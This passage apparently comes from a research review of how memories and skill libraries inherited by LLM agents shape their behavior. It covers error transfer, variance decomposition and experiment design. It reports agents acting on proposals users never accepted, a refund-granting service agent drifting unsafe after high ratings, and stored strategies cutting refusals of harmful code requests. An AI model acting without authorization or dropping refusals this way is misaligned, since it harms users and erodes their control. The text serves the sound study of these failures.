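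The appearance of a skill predicts very little about how much it will help. Huang and colleagues rewrote skills as numbered lists, bulleted lists, checklists and prose, and found no significant effect on any reader. They also asked GPT-5.4 which of two skills would help more, and it was right 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the true difference was at least 5 percentage points, it usually picked the worse skill and was right only 15.8% of the time.

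Three features distinguished the more useful skills: they explained how a failure happens, gave a specific action, and listed risky actions to avoid. One useful spreadsheet skill told the agent to calculate values in advance when the program didn't evaluate formulas, while a less useful one offered only general advice about procedure. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because Huang and colleagues derived the criteria from high-gap pairs in the same grid. As a better test, they gave the criteria to the writers. The resulting skills were more useful in all nine cases, but by only 1.55 percentage points on average.

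It also seems to help if the notes address mistakes made by the agent that uses them. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) built two libraries of rules for writing short video dramas, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their main experiments. For one, an agent extracted rules from professional scripts. For the other, it tried to recreate each script from an outline, and a second agent compared the attempt with the original. Professional episodes often stop in the middle of the action. On new stories, the agent ended 34% of episodes this way with no library, 32% with the extracted rules, and 67% with the rules based on its own attempts. The professional writers did so in 62%.

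This is a change in writing habits and not necessarily in quality, but it suggests why some libraries may not transfer. Corrections to one model's habits help another model only if it has the same habits. Qwen 4B's spreadsheet workarounds are an extreme case, since they corrected problems that Gemini didn't have.

The safest way to predict how notes will affect an agent is therefore to test them with that agent, on tasks that the writer of the notes didn't use. Tang and colleagues accepted changes to Qwen 4B's skills when those changes raised Qwen 4B's validation score. That check couldn't detect that the same skills would lower Gemini's score by 32.4 points, but running Gemini with them on the validation tasks probably would have revealed the drop.

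## Whether errors and unsafe habits pass to the successor

A validation score would miss some kinds of harm, because a successor can pick up a bad habit and still score well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings, so it begins to offer refunds nobody asked for. The customers are pleased, and a success score based on their ratings goes up while the company loses money.

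### Outcomes other than success

The paired comparison still works for such habits, but each habit needs its own test tasks.

| Outcome | Test tasks | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones that look similar | Refusals of each kind, and harmful requests that the agent carries out |
| Caution | Costly or irreversible actions, only some of which the user has authorized | How often the agent acts and how often it asks first |
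| Honesty | Tasks that the agent can't finish or check | Claims in its final report that the log contradicts |
| Repeated mistakes | New tasks that leave room for a mistake already in the store | Runs that make that particular mistake |

The first two rows need both kinds of task because otherwise an agent that refuses every request, or always asks, would get a perfect score. For repeated mistakes, the arm without the store shows how often the model makes the mistake anyway.

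Unsafe acts may be rare, so a test that finds none can be weak evidence of safety. If an agent behaves safely in all of n independent runs, its true rate of unsafe behavior could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 7.5% for 40 runs.

### Refusals with and without stored strategies

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distill strategies from its runs. They then gave it requests from RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark, to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. In a third condition, they added a reminder that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide for itself.

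| Text in the prompt | Refused | Harmful request succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Strategies and reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, on which refusals fell from 159 to 87. Harmful requests succeeded in 33 cases, and in the remaining 40 the agent neither refused nor succeeded. An experimenter should report both refusals and successful attacks, since the drop in refusals alone would overstate the harm and successful attacks alone would understate the change in behavior.

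Chance can't explain a loss of 72 refusals, but the cause is unclear. The strategies came from fixing bugs in ordinary software, so they probably didn't recommend writing malicious code. Perhaps any long text about solving programming tasks leads the model to treat the next request as another programming task. This comparison has no control text, so it can't rule out such a presence effect. Shao and colleagues describe the result as a decline that comes with accumulating experience, but they measured refusals only twice, before and after, so the first strategy alone could have caused the whole drop.

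In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, memories of past actions and the feedback on them. In one case, the memories showed a medical agent receiving good feedback for reassuring patients. When a user reported a gunshot wound, the agent suggested deep breathing. Across 40 such cases, the models never acted unsafely without the memories, but did so 71.8% of the time on average with them. The reminder reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the memories and test questions by hand, so these rates show how easily a memory can mislead a model, but not how often this happens with the memories of working agents.

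Shao and colleagues also followed a service agent on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 simulated conversations, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and they believe this one incident caused the change. They may be right, but each answer in a ten-question test moves the rate by 10 percentage points, and their explanation is based on a single sequence of conversations. Returning to round 60, deleting the record of that refund and rerunning the test would check their explanation.

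*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would suit a check for inherited errors and unsafe habits. The experimenters stop a run just before an action and continue it twice from the same state, once with all memories intact and once after a model has rewritten a single memory to remove the suspect instruction. Both continuations use the same model, tools and random seed. The experimenters record whether the next action changed, whether a violation disappeared and whether the agent returned to its task. They repeat each pair and use the majority result. The paper focuses on misleading entries that outsiders plant in an agent's memory, for instance through web pages it reads, but the method should work equally well on entries the agent wrote itself.

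Altering one memory at a time can miss harmful records that duplicate each other. If two records both link refunds with high ratings, the agent may go on offering refunds when only one is altered, so both will appear harmless. Agents that write down the same lesson after every few tasks will often have such duplicates, so an experimenter should also alter similar records together.

### Proposals that the user never accepted

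A memory can also misreport what a user agreed to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, it offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to a birthday party on a free evening. If the user agreed to the arrangement, the assistant should accept the invitation. Otherwise, it should ask the user first. Human annotators agreed with the actions the benchmark labels as correct in 88% of cases.

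Chen and colleagues ran two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems switched on and off. They also inspected the stored records:

| Agent and model | Stored ignored proposals recorded as confirmed or as user facts | Change in acting on ignored proposals with memory on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 97% | +14 pp |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 98% | +11 pp |
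| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 86% | +6 pp |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 100% | +4 pp |

The first column leaves out proposals that the agents didn't store. A false record doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In the last row, OpenJarvis with DeepSeek recorded every stored proposal incorrectly but acted on ignored proposals only slightly more often.

In one case, another memory system, LangMem, stored an assistant's suggestion as the user's own preference. The assistant had suggested choosing audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. All four models that later loaded this memory bought an audiobook on that basis without asking. A successor cannot tell from such a note that the user never agreed.

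Faulty notes are only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues also wrote versions of each history in which the assistant never made the proposal. Across four memory systems and four models, agents took the proposed action 9 to 38 percentage points more often after an ignored proposal than after none. The difference was 23 to 44 points when agents had the full conversation instead of a memory. Many of these agents took the action even though they could see that the user had changed the subject.

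The agents did better when they were told explicitly whether the user had accepted a proposal. Compared with giving the models only the proposal's content, adding this label raised the share of matched pairs in which the agent both acted after acceptance and asked after silence from 9% to 34% for Qwen and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek. So it matters whether a note records who proposed an arrangement and whether the user agreed, although even with that information the agents got most pairs wrong.

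### Similar tasks, similar outputs

Ordinary mistakes can return in much the same way. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, that retrieve records of similar past tasks. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. For each new task, the experimenters measured how similar the task was to the retrieved one (input similarity) and how similar the agent's output was to the stored one (output similarity). For the health-records agent, input similarity compares embeddings of the two questions, and output similarity is a score from a program that detects copied code.

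The two similarities rose together, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. On its own, this doesn't prove that the agent copies, because similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so the outputs would resemble each other even if the agent ignored its memory. An experimenter could test this by having the agent answer the same questions without the records and comparing those outputs with the stored ones. For the driving agent, the appendix also describes output similarity as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

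The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before for every task, but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Success rose immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been lowering it. When the agent stored all its runs, the gap in success between the original and corrected versions widened as it worked. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to error propagation, in which the agent copies an error, stores the result and later copies it again.

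Another possible reason is that the founding store contained only correct records, and the agent's own runs gradually outnumbered them. The agent would therefore retrieve more and more wrong records even if none of the errors were copied from earlier ones. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenters would have to trace particular errors from one record to the next.

They also compared four rules for what to store. The strict rule kept a run only if it matched the correct answer closely enough, and another had a language model judge this.

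| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run hurt two of the agents, while the strict check helped all three. A successor that follows its records closely can therefore gain a lot from good ones, but the strict check requires someone who knows the right answers. The effect of deleting records that had led to poor results also depended on having that knowledge. For the network agent, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the model's judgment.

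Saved code can carry errors as well. In 25 cases, Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The saved tool had a vulnerability in 34.5% of the second tasks. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so only about half of the failures came from the inherited code. Even that share may be too high, because a model that writes a vulnerable tool for the first task might write the same one for the second without the saved copy.

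### Lessons that come back after deletion

Deleting a bad lesson doesn't delete the runs that it influenced. An agent may then study those runs and write the same lesson again, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call error reproduction. They break the process into three probabilities:

P(a bad lesson with a bad parent enters the store) = q · α · η

A lesson's parents are the stored lessons that were in the prompt during the runs it draws on. If q is the chance that at least one parent is bad, α is the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and η is the chance that the agent stores it, then the chance of all three is qαη. If these values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, that chance would be 18% for each new lesson. Filtering new lessons lowers η, and excluding runs that had bad lessons in the prompt lowers q.

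Wang and colleagues report two relevant results, which differ greatly in how strong their evidence is. The first comes from a controlled comparison, in which the experimenters chose which skills the agent got and kept the tasks and the model the same. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Both skills in a pair covered the same kind of task, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the same 30 tasks in each condition, and succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the useful skills and 20% with the harmful ones.

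The experiment is also small. If each task ran once, the agent completed a net six more tasks with the useful skills than with the harmful ones, which gives p ≈ 0.03 in the most favorable case and p ≈ 0.07 if a single task went the other way. With the harmful skills, it completed only about one fewer task than with no skills, so the experiment shows little harm from loading them. The experiment ends after one generation, before the agent writes any lessons of its own.

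The second result covers several generations but shows only an association. After the runs, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other lessons. The largest gap in flag rate was 0.55, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

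Parents were not flagged at random, so task difficulty alone could produce such a gap. Suppose lessons have no effect, and an agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Lessons about hard tasks will get flags because the agent retrieves them when it is likely to fail. New lessons from those runs will also concern hard tasks and get flags for the same reason. The gap could then approach 1.0 without any error passing from parent to child.

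The flags are also noisy, because a lesson could be flagged after only three retrievals. A lesson with three retrievals is flagged unless at least two of the three tasks succeed, so if an agent succeeds half the time, a harmless lesson has a 50% chance of being flagged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't establish a cause, and they don't have the number of lessons in each group.

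Another experiment is more informative about storing lessons in general. Two versions of an agent wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other kept it for later tasks. After ten rounds, the version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. This could be because the stored guidance contained inherited errors, took up space in the prompt, or fit the new task badly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

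### Repeated chains from altered and unaltered stores

To show that an error passes through several generations, an experimenter would have to introduce one deliberately and follow it. Xiong and colleagues came close when they added random noise to the driving agent's initial records, and its success dropped within 500 tasks. But the agent stored nothing new in that test, so no later record could inherit the noise. The evidence on the inherited unit error in SkillsBench and the planted contradictions in coding projects also covers only the first successor.

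A suitable error is easy to recognize in a log and rare among agents that never loaded it. For the project with the Redis tests, the unaltered store might contain the first of these invented notes and the altered store the second:

```
If an API test fails once, find the cause before you go on.
If an API test fails once, ignore it and go on to the next.
```

The experiment would then run as follows:

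1. Make two copies of one founding store that differ only in this note.
2. Start many separate chains from each copy. In every generation, a fresh agent loads the store, works through a batch of new tasks and writes notes for the next agent.
3. Give the chains in both arms the same tasks in the same order.
4. After each generation, freeze a copy of the store and test it on separate tasks. Keep the logs of these tests out of the chain.
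5. Count how often the agent ignores a first failure. Have labelers who don't know the arm check whether the store still contains the advice in any wording.

Wang and colleagues' experiments already include the third and fourth steps, with ten rounds of 50 tasks each. The fourth step's test can also include harmful requests and unauthorized actions, to see whether one careless habit leads to others.

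The quantity of interest is the difference between the arms in generation g, and how much of it survives to the next:

D(g) = (error rate in altered chains) − (error rate in unaltered chains)

r = D(g + 1) / D(g)

Suppose agents ignore the first failure in 60% of tests with the altered store and 20% with the unaltered one, so D(1) is 40 percentage points. If r is 0.5, the difference falls to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points over the next four generations, and the habit dies out. If r stays near 1, the habit is passed on intact, and if r is above 1, it grows stronger. The unaltered chains are essential because both sets of chains could end up at 50%. The habit would then be common, but agents would be acquiring it on their own rather than from the founding note.

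One more arm would test whether agents reproduce an error after the note containing it is deleted. In some of the altered chains, the experimenter deletes the bad note after the first generation, along with any new note that repeats it, but keeps the run records. If the bad advice reappears in later notes more often than in the unaltered chains, agents must be recovering it from the records.

The number of chains matters more than the number of tasks in each, because every task in a chain depends on the same evolving store. If the error rate varies between chains with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 20 chains per arm give a margin of error on D of about 12 points, and 80 chains give about 6. Three chains per arm, which is what Wang and colleagues' random seeds would provide, give a margin of at least 32 points. Agents might drop a wrong file path as soon as it produces an error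 message but keep a careless habit much longer, so the experiment would need several founding stores with different kinds of error.

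## Calculating how much behavioral variance stored state explains

The variance explained by stored state is the share of run-to-run variation that comes from the stored state rather than from the task, the model, the harness or luck. A gain in percentage points measures only how far stored state moves an agent's average result. The variance explained also affects how far selection can act on lineages of self-copying agents.

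### The share for pass-or-fail runs

Score each run 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the overall pass rate is p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). Now suppose half the runs load stored state and pass at a rate of p₁, while the other half load none and pass at p₀. Each arm's average then lies (p₁ − p₀)/2 away from p, and the variance between the arms is the square of that distance. So:

share = ((p₁ − p₀) / 2)² / (p(1 − p))

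Li and colleagues don't report this share for SkillsBench, but their published averages, 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, are enough to calculate it:

(0.166 / 2)² / (0.422 × 0.578) ≈ 0.028

Skills therefore explain about 2.8% of the variance of single runs. (The formula assumes no partial credit, but counting only fully solved runs also gives 2.8%.)

The benchmark's most responsive task, which involves replaying a language model's prefix cache, went from 1.9% to 94.4%:

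(0.925 / 2)² / (0.4815 × 0.5185) ≈ 0.86

On the cache task, skills explain about 86% of the variance. Both figures are correct because they describe different sets of runs. On this task, 1 of 54 runs passed without skills and 51 of 54 passed with them, so whether a run had skills nearly determines its result. Across the whole benchmark, a run with skills may still fail because the task is hard or the model is weak, and a run without them may pass because the task is easy.

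A useful gain in pass rate can explain only a small share of the variance. When the two pass rates are equally far above and below 50%, the share equals the square of the gain, so a gain of 10 percentage points explains 1% of the variance and a gain of 20 points explains 4%. The gain is the better measure for deciding whether to install skills. On SkillsBench, it is about one extra success in every six runs.

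### How one benchmark can give 3%, 39% and 86%

The share also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose notes raise the pass rate from 30% to 70% on some set of tasks, which gives a share of 16%. Adding an equal number of tasks that no agent can solve lowers the rates to 15% and 35% and cuts the share to about 5%, although the notes help just as much on the original tasks. The share also depends on how many runs are in each condition. If 90% of the SkillsBench runs had loaded skills, instead of half, the share would be 1.0% instead of 2.8%, because runs would differ less in whether they loaded skills.

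Averaging the runs first changes the share even more. SkillsBench has 36 average pass rates, one with skills and one without for each of its 18 combinations of model and harness. By the same kind of calculation, skills account for 39% of the variance among those averages, the choice of model and harness for 56%, and interaction and noise for the other 5%. Every average covers the same 87 tasks, each run three times, so differences in task difficulty add no variance and most of the random variation between runs averages out. Anyone who reports a share therefore needs to say which runs it covers and whether it refers to single runs or to averages.

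### Having a library and which library it is

None of these figures measures whether it matters which library an agent loads. Suppose agents pass 40% of tasks without notes, 60% with library A and 20% with library B. An experimenter who tests only A finds a gain of 20 percentage points and misses the loss from B. One who loads A in half the runs with notes and B in the other half finds no average effect. Yet among the runs with notes, the choice of library explains (0.4 / 2)² / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 17% of the variance. If both libraries had raised the rate to 60%, the choice between them would explain none of the variance, though having a library would explain 4%.

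The AppWorld results of Wang and colleagues provide a small real example. Agents scored 23% with no skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. If half the runs had a library, split evenly between useful and harmful, having one would explain about 0.6% of the variance. Among the runs with a library, whether it was useful or harmful would explain 4.8%. But the two kinds differed by design, so the second figure is weak evidence about libraries that agents would write in ordinary work.

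To estimate the variance between libraries, experimenters need several libraries, each from a separate earlier run, and every library has to meet the same tasks and the same readers. The full list of sources is:

| Source of variance | Example | What the experiment has to include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having a library | Agents pass more often with notes than without | Runs with and without notes |
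| Which library | Agents pass more often with A than with B | Several libraries |
| Task | Some bugs are harder to fix | Several tasks |
| Model and harness | Some agents are better at fixing bugs | Several models, each in every harness |
| Interactions | A helps in one harness and hurts in another | Every library with every task and agent |
| Run-to-run randomness | The same agent, library and task give a pass and then a fail | Repeats of every combination |

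Interactions can hide a library's effect completely. Zhou and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B collect memory on one year's problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, then froze it and tested the model on the next year's. The memory improved accuracy in one harness, OpenCode, and reduced it in two others. An average over the three could easily come out near zero. (The harnesses also stored the experience differently, OpenCode as earlier solutions and the others as summaries, so the form of the memory may be responsible.)

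Repeats are essential for telling an interaction from luck. If library A fails once on a task where B succeeds, the two may suit different tasks, or A may have been unlucky. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks scored by language models, therefore uses three repeats of every combination.

Dong and colleagues' planned design has such repeats but no rival libraries. Huang tested one generated skill for each kind of data work and notes that measuring how much such skills vary would require several per kind. Repeating the test with a single library doesn't measure that variation. *V-Gym* (2026), which evolves a bank of skills for visual reasoning, reports the spread of three test runs and notes that this spread doesn't measure how much separately evolved banks would differ.

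### Published decompositions

No published study seems to have separated the variance between libraries from these other sources. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews which quantity each study of tools and skills estimates, and lists retrieval effects, availability effects and the effects of combining skills. One study it mentions ran each task once per condition and so couldn't estimate variance.

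Decompositions of variance do exist for models and harnesses. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model explained 58% of the variance, the harness 12%, the interaction between them 12%, and run-to-run variation 18%. They averaged scores over tasks before splitting the variance, so these figures are comparable with the 39% above but not with the 2.8%. The true interaction share is probably smaller than 12%, because averages of three runs still contain random variation. The run-to-run share has 50 degrees of freedom and the interaction has 16, so noise alone would produce an interaction share of about 6% (18% × 16/50).

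These shares also depend on which models are included. With all five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task, but with only the three main models, changing the harness moved scores more on the tasks about long patient histories. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes that harnesses can matter more than models, but it tested three models chosen because they scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard.

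When variance is calculated across individual tasks, task difficulty usually explains most of it. In Huang's data-science experiment, the average pass rate ranged from 67.3% to 68.5% across five conditions, from no skill to a complete one. Based on the published averages, the condition explains about 0.01% of the variance, the model about 4% and the task over 60%. The rest comes mostly from differences in which tasks suit which models, plus chance.

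Luck probably explains more of the variance in reasoning scores than the roughly 1% that *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes to repeats. The paper leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and most of that is probably run-to-run randomness too. Its repeat effect measures only whether a whole run through the benchmark goes better or worse than usual. A single question that the model gets right on one run and wrong on the next would count toward the unexplained quarter.

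Two studies come closer to separating the variance by library. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes an agent that learns how to manage its memory while it works through a stream of tasks. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the standard deviation of its score was 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 points from randomness in the model. If these two sources are independent, task order accounts for 1.8² / (1.8² + 1.1²), or 73%, of their combined variance. Task order affects what the agent has stored at each point, but it also determines which tasks the agent meets before it has learned anything. Estimating the variance between libraries would require freezing the finished libraries and testing them on the same new tasks.

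*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) reshuffled the tasks from which four models built their skills and ran everything again. The average effects hardly moved:

| Kind of skill | Original order | Reshuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole task, text | −1.3 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Whole task, code | −8.6 pp | −6.9 pp |
| Subtask, text | +3.8 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Subtask, code | +2.0 pp | +2.5 pp |

So the method of writing skills seems to matter much more than the order of the experience behind them. But these results are averages over models and benchmarks, and individual libraries could differ a good deal while the averages stay the same.

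### Four libraries, with the noise removed

Equally good libraries will still get different scores by chance, and chance also inflates the simple two-arm share. If stored state has no effect, the share calculated from N total runs still averages 1/(N − 1), which is 20% for Voyager's three trials per arm (N = 6). Voyager's pickaxe result, 3 of 3 trials with the code library and 2 of 3 without, also gives a share of exactly 20%.

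In an invented experiment, one agent makes 100 independent runs with each of four libraries:

| Library | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 40% | 50% | 55% | 65% |

1. The mean is 52.5%, and the libraries deviate from it by −12.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +12.5 pp. The squares add up to 325. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of libraries, gives an observed variance of 108 square percentage points.
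2. The average of p(1 − p) over the four libraries is 0.241. Dividing by 100 runs gives 0.00241, or 24 square percentage points of sampling noise.
3. Subtracting leaves 108 − 24 = 84, a standard deviation of about 9 pp between libraries.
4. The share of single-run variance is 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.241), or 3.4%.

With only 20 runs per library, the same pass rates would mean 8, 10, 11 and 13 successes. The noise would be 0.241 / 20, or 121 square percentage points, which is more than the whole observed variance. The estimate is then negative, and researchers usually report it as zero. A zero shows only that chance could have produced a spread this wide, and the libraries may still differ in quality.

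When every library runs on the same T tasks, r times each, the variance of the library averages is approximately:

V(library) + V(library × task) / T + V(run) / (T × r)

More repeats shrink only the last term, while more tasks shrink the last two. Adding tasks therefore matters if a library looks good only because it suits the tasks in the test. An experimenter can estimate the terms from a pilot and use them to calculate how many tasks and repeats to run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes this kind of calculation, called a decision study, for agent benchmarks.

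But more tasks and repeats can't make up for too few libraries. If library effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the four-library example runs from about 3 to 38 pp. With 20 libraries and the same observed spread, it would run from about 6 to 14 pp. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows the problem in real data. It used four harnesses, four benchmarks and a handful of models to estimate how well the models' safety rankings would hold up under other harnesses and benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

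The correction can also be applied to the writers' averages in Huang and colleagues' grid, where the scores are consistent with 402 runs per pairing for household tasks and 600 for spreadsheets. For household tasks, the variance between writers is 0.7 square percentage points, and noise could produce up to 0.9, so noise may explain all of it. For spreadsheets, the variance is 2.3 and noise accounts for at most 0.6, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. This remaining spread includes both differences between writers and chance variation in the particular skills each one wrote.

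*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) uses a cruder check when comparing skills produced by optimization methods with the skill they started from. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average success of seven of the nine optimized skills differed from the starting skill's by less than the gap between the starting skill's best and worst runs. Some of these seven differences may still be real, because single runs vary more than averages do. But the average scores alone would have suggested a ranking that the data don't support.

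### The comparison with heritability

Biologists define the heritability of a trait as the share of its variance in a population that comes from genetic differences. The share of behavioral variance that comes from differences between libraries is the same sort of ratio, and both are commonly misread as measuring how much a trait depends on genes or a behavior depends on the library. Genes give people ten fingers, but most of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low. Likewise, if every agent loads the same library, the library explains none of the variance between agents, however much they all depend on it. The same is true of the model's weights when every agent shares them.

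The comparison with heritability fails in several ways, one of which helps the experimenter. Biologists often have to infer heritability from how closely relatives resemble each other, and relatives also tend to share an environment. An experimenter can assign libraries to agents at random and run each one hundreds of times. Outside the laboratory, though, libraries and environments are usually correlated. A lineage that works on one project passes down notes about that project, so its good results may come from familiar tasks as much as from good notes.

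An agent can also perform the same work many times with the same library, so the single-run share is a poor guide to selection. In the four-library example, the library explains 3.4% of the variance of single runs. But if a user judges each lineage by its average over 100 runs, the variance of those averages is 108, of which 84, or 78%, comes from the library. Small differences between libraries can therefore affect selection if lineages last long enough.

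The most serious difference is in transmission. Genes mostly reach the next generation unchanged, while an agent can rewrite its whole library, including with lessons from its own work. Animal breeders predict the response to selection with the equation

R = h² × S

where S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability due to genes whose effects simply add up. Putting the library share in place of h² would be a mistake, because it describes a single generation. If agents rewrite their notes so thoroughly that nothing of the difference survives, R is zero even when the library explains most of the variance. The closer equivalent of h² is the slope that relates successors' behavior to their predecessors', which takes chains of several generations to measure.

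### Behavior beyond pass or fail

With eight of the nine optimized skills tested, agents read more input tokens in every run than in any run with the starting skill, though most of the success rates were indistinguishable.

One way to measure such a change is to compare how often the agent takes each action at the same point in a task. In this invented case, it is about to fix a bug in the project whose tests need Redis:

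| First action | Without the note | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start Redis | 10% | 60% |
| Run the tests | 60% | 30% |
| Read the configuration | 30% | 10% |

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance here is ½ × (50 + 30 + 20), or 50%. A distance of 0% would mean the distributions are identical, and 100% would mean they have no actions in common.

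Repeat runs with the same stored state also differ, so the distance needs a baseline. Two batches of 20 runs without the note would typically be about 16% apart by chance. To test whether chance could also explain the 50%, an experimenter can pool the runs from both arms, divide them at random into two new groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this thousands of times. If the random groups are almost never as far apart as the real arms, the note probably changed the agent's behavior.

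A related calculation extends variance explained to any kind of behavior. It needs only a distance between two runs, such as the number of edits that turn one sequence of actions into the other:

share = 1 − (average distance between runs with the same stored state) / (average distance between any two runs)

If the distance is 0 when two runs have the same result and 1 when they don't, this formula gives exactly the pass-or-fail share. For the first actions in the table, two runs from the same arm differ 54% of the time and two runs from the whole pool differ 63.5% of the time, so the note explains about 15% of the variation. With several libraries instead of two arms, the formula gives the between-library share, which again needs a noise correction.

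A change in behavior may also be a change in consistency. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, gave agents 25 psychological tasks with five kinds of memory, from none to a full history of the current run. They scored each choice by its log probability under a model trained on people's choices. On average, that score equals:

−(randomness of the agent's choices) − (divergence from people's choices)

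The first term is the entropy and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), where P is the agent's distribution of choices and Q is people's. If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, an agent that does the same has no divergence and scores −0.67. An agent that always chooses A behaves less like people but scores higher, at −0.51. Cao and colleagues found that memory raised scores mainly by making choices more predictable, not more human-like. Their agents started every run with an empty memory, so this isn't evidence about inheritance, but inherited notes could also raise scores without making choices more human-like.

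Inherited text may well make an agent's behavior more consistent from run to run. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent with skills it had created got the same reward in all five runs on 34 of 47 tasks. The count leaves out 28 tasks for which the agent produced no usable skill, and those were probably harder. A variance share based on averages would miss a change in consistency, so experimenters should also report the spread within each arm.

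*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that it matters whose memory an agent loads. In the study, 50 agents on the same model talked to each other for days, each with its own persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. The experimenters then swapped memories between agents. Across 20 pairs, the recipient's measured behavior moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's.

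That 60% isn't a share of variance, because swapping the persona prompts also moved recipients about 60% of the way, and two separate shares of the same total can't add up to 120%. The two effects probably overlap, since an agent's persona shapes what it writes down. Alisch and colleagues also ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions, so each persona ended up with ten different memories. Loading each of the ten into fresh copies of the same agent several times would measure the share of behavioral variance that comes from differences between memories, with the persona held constant.
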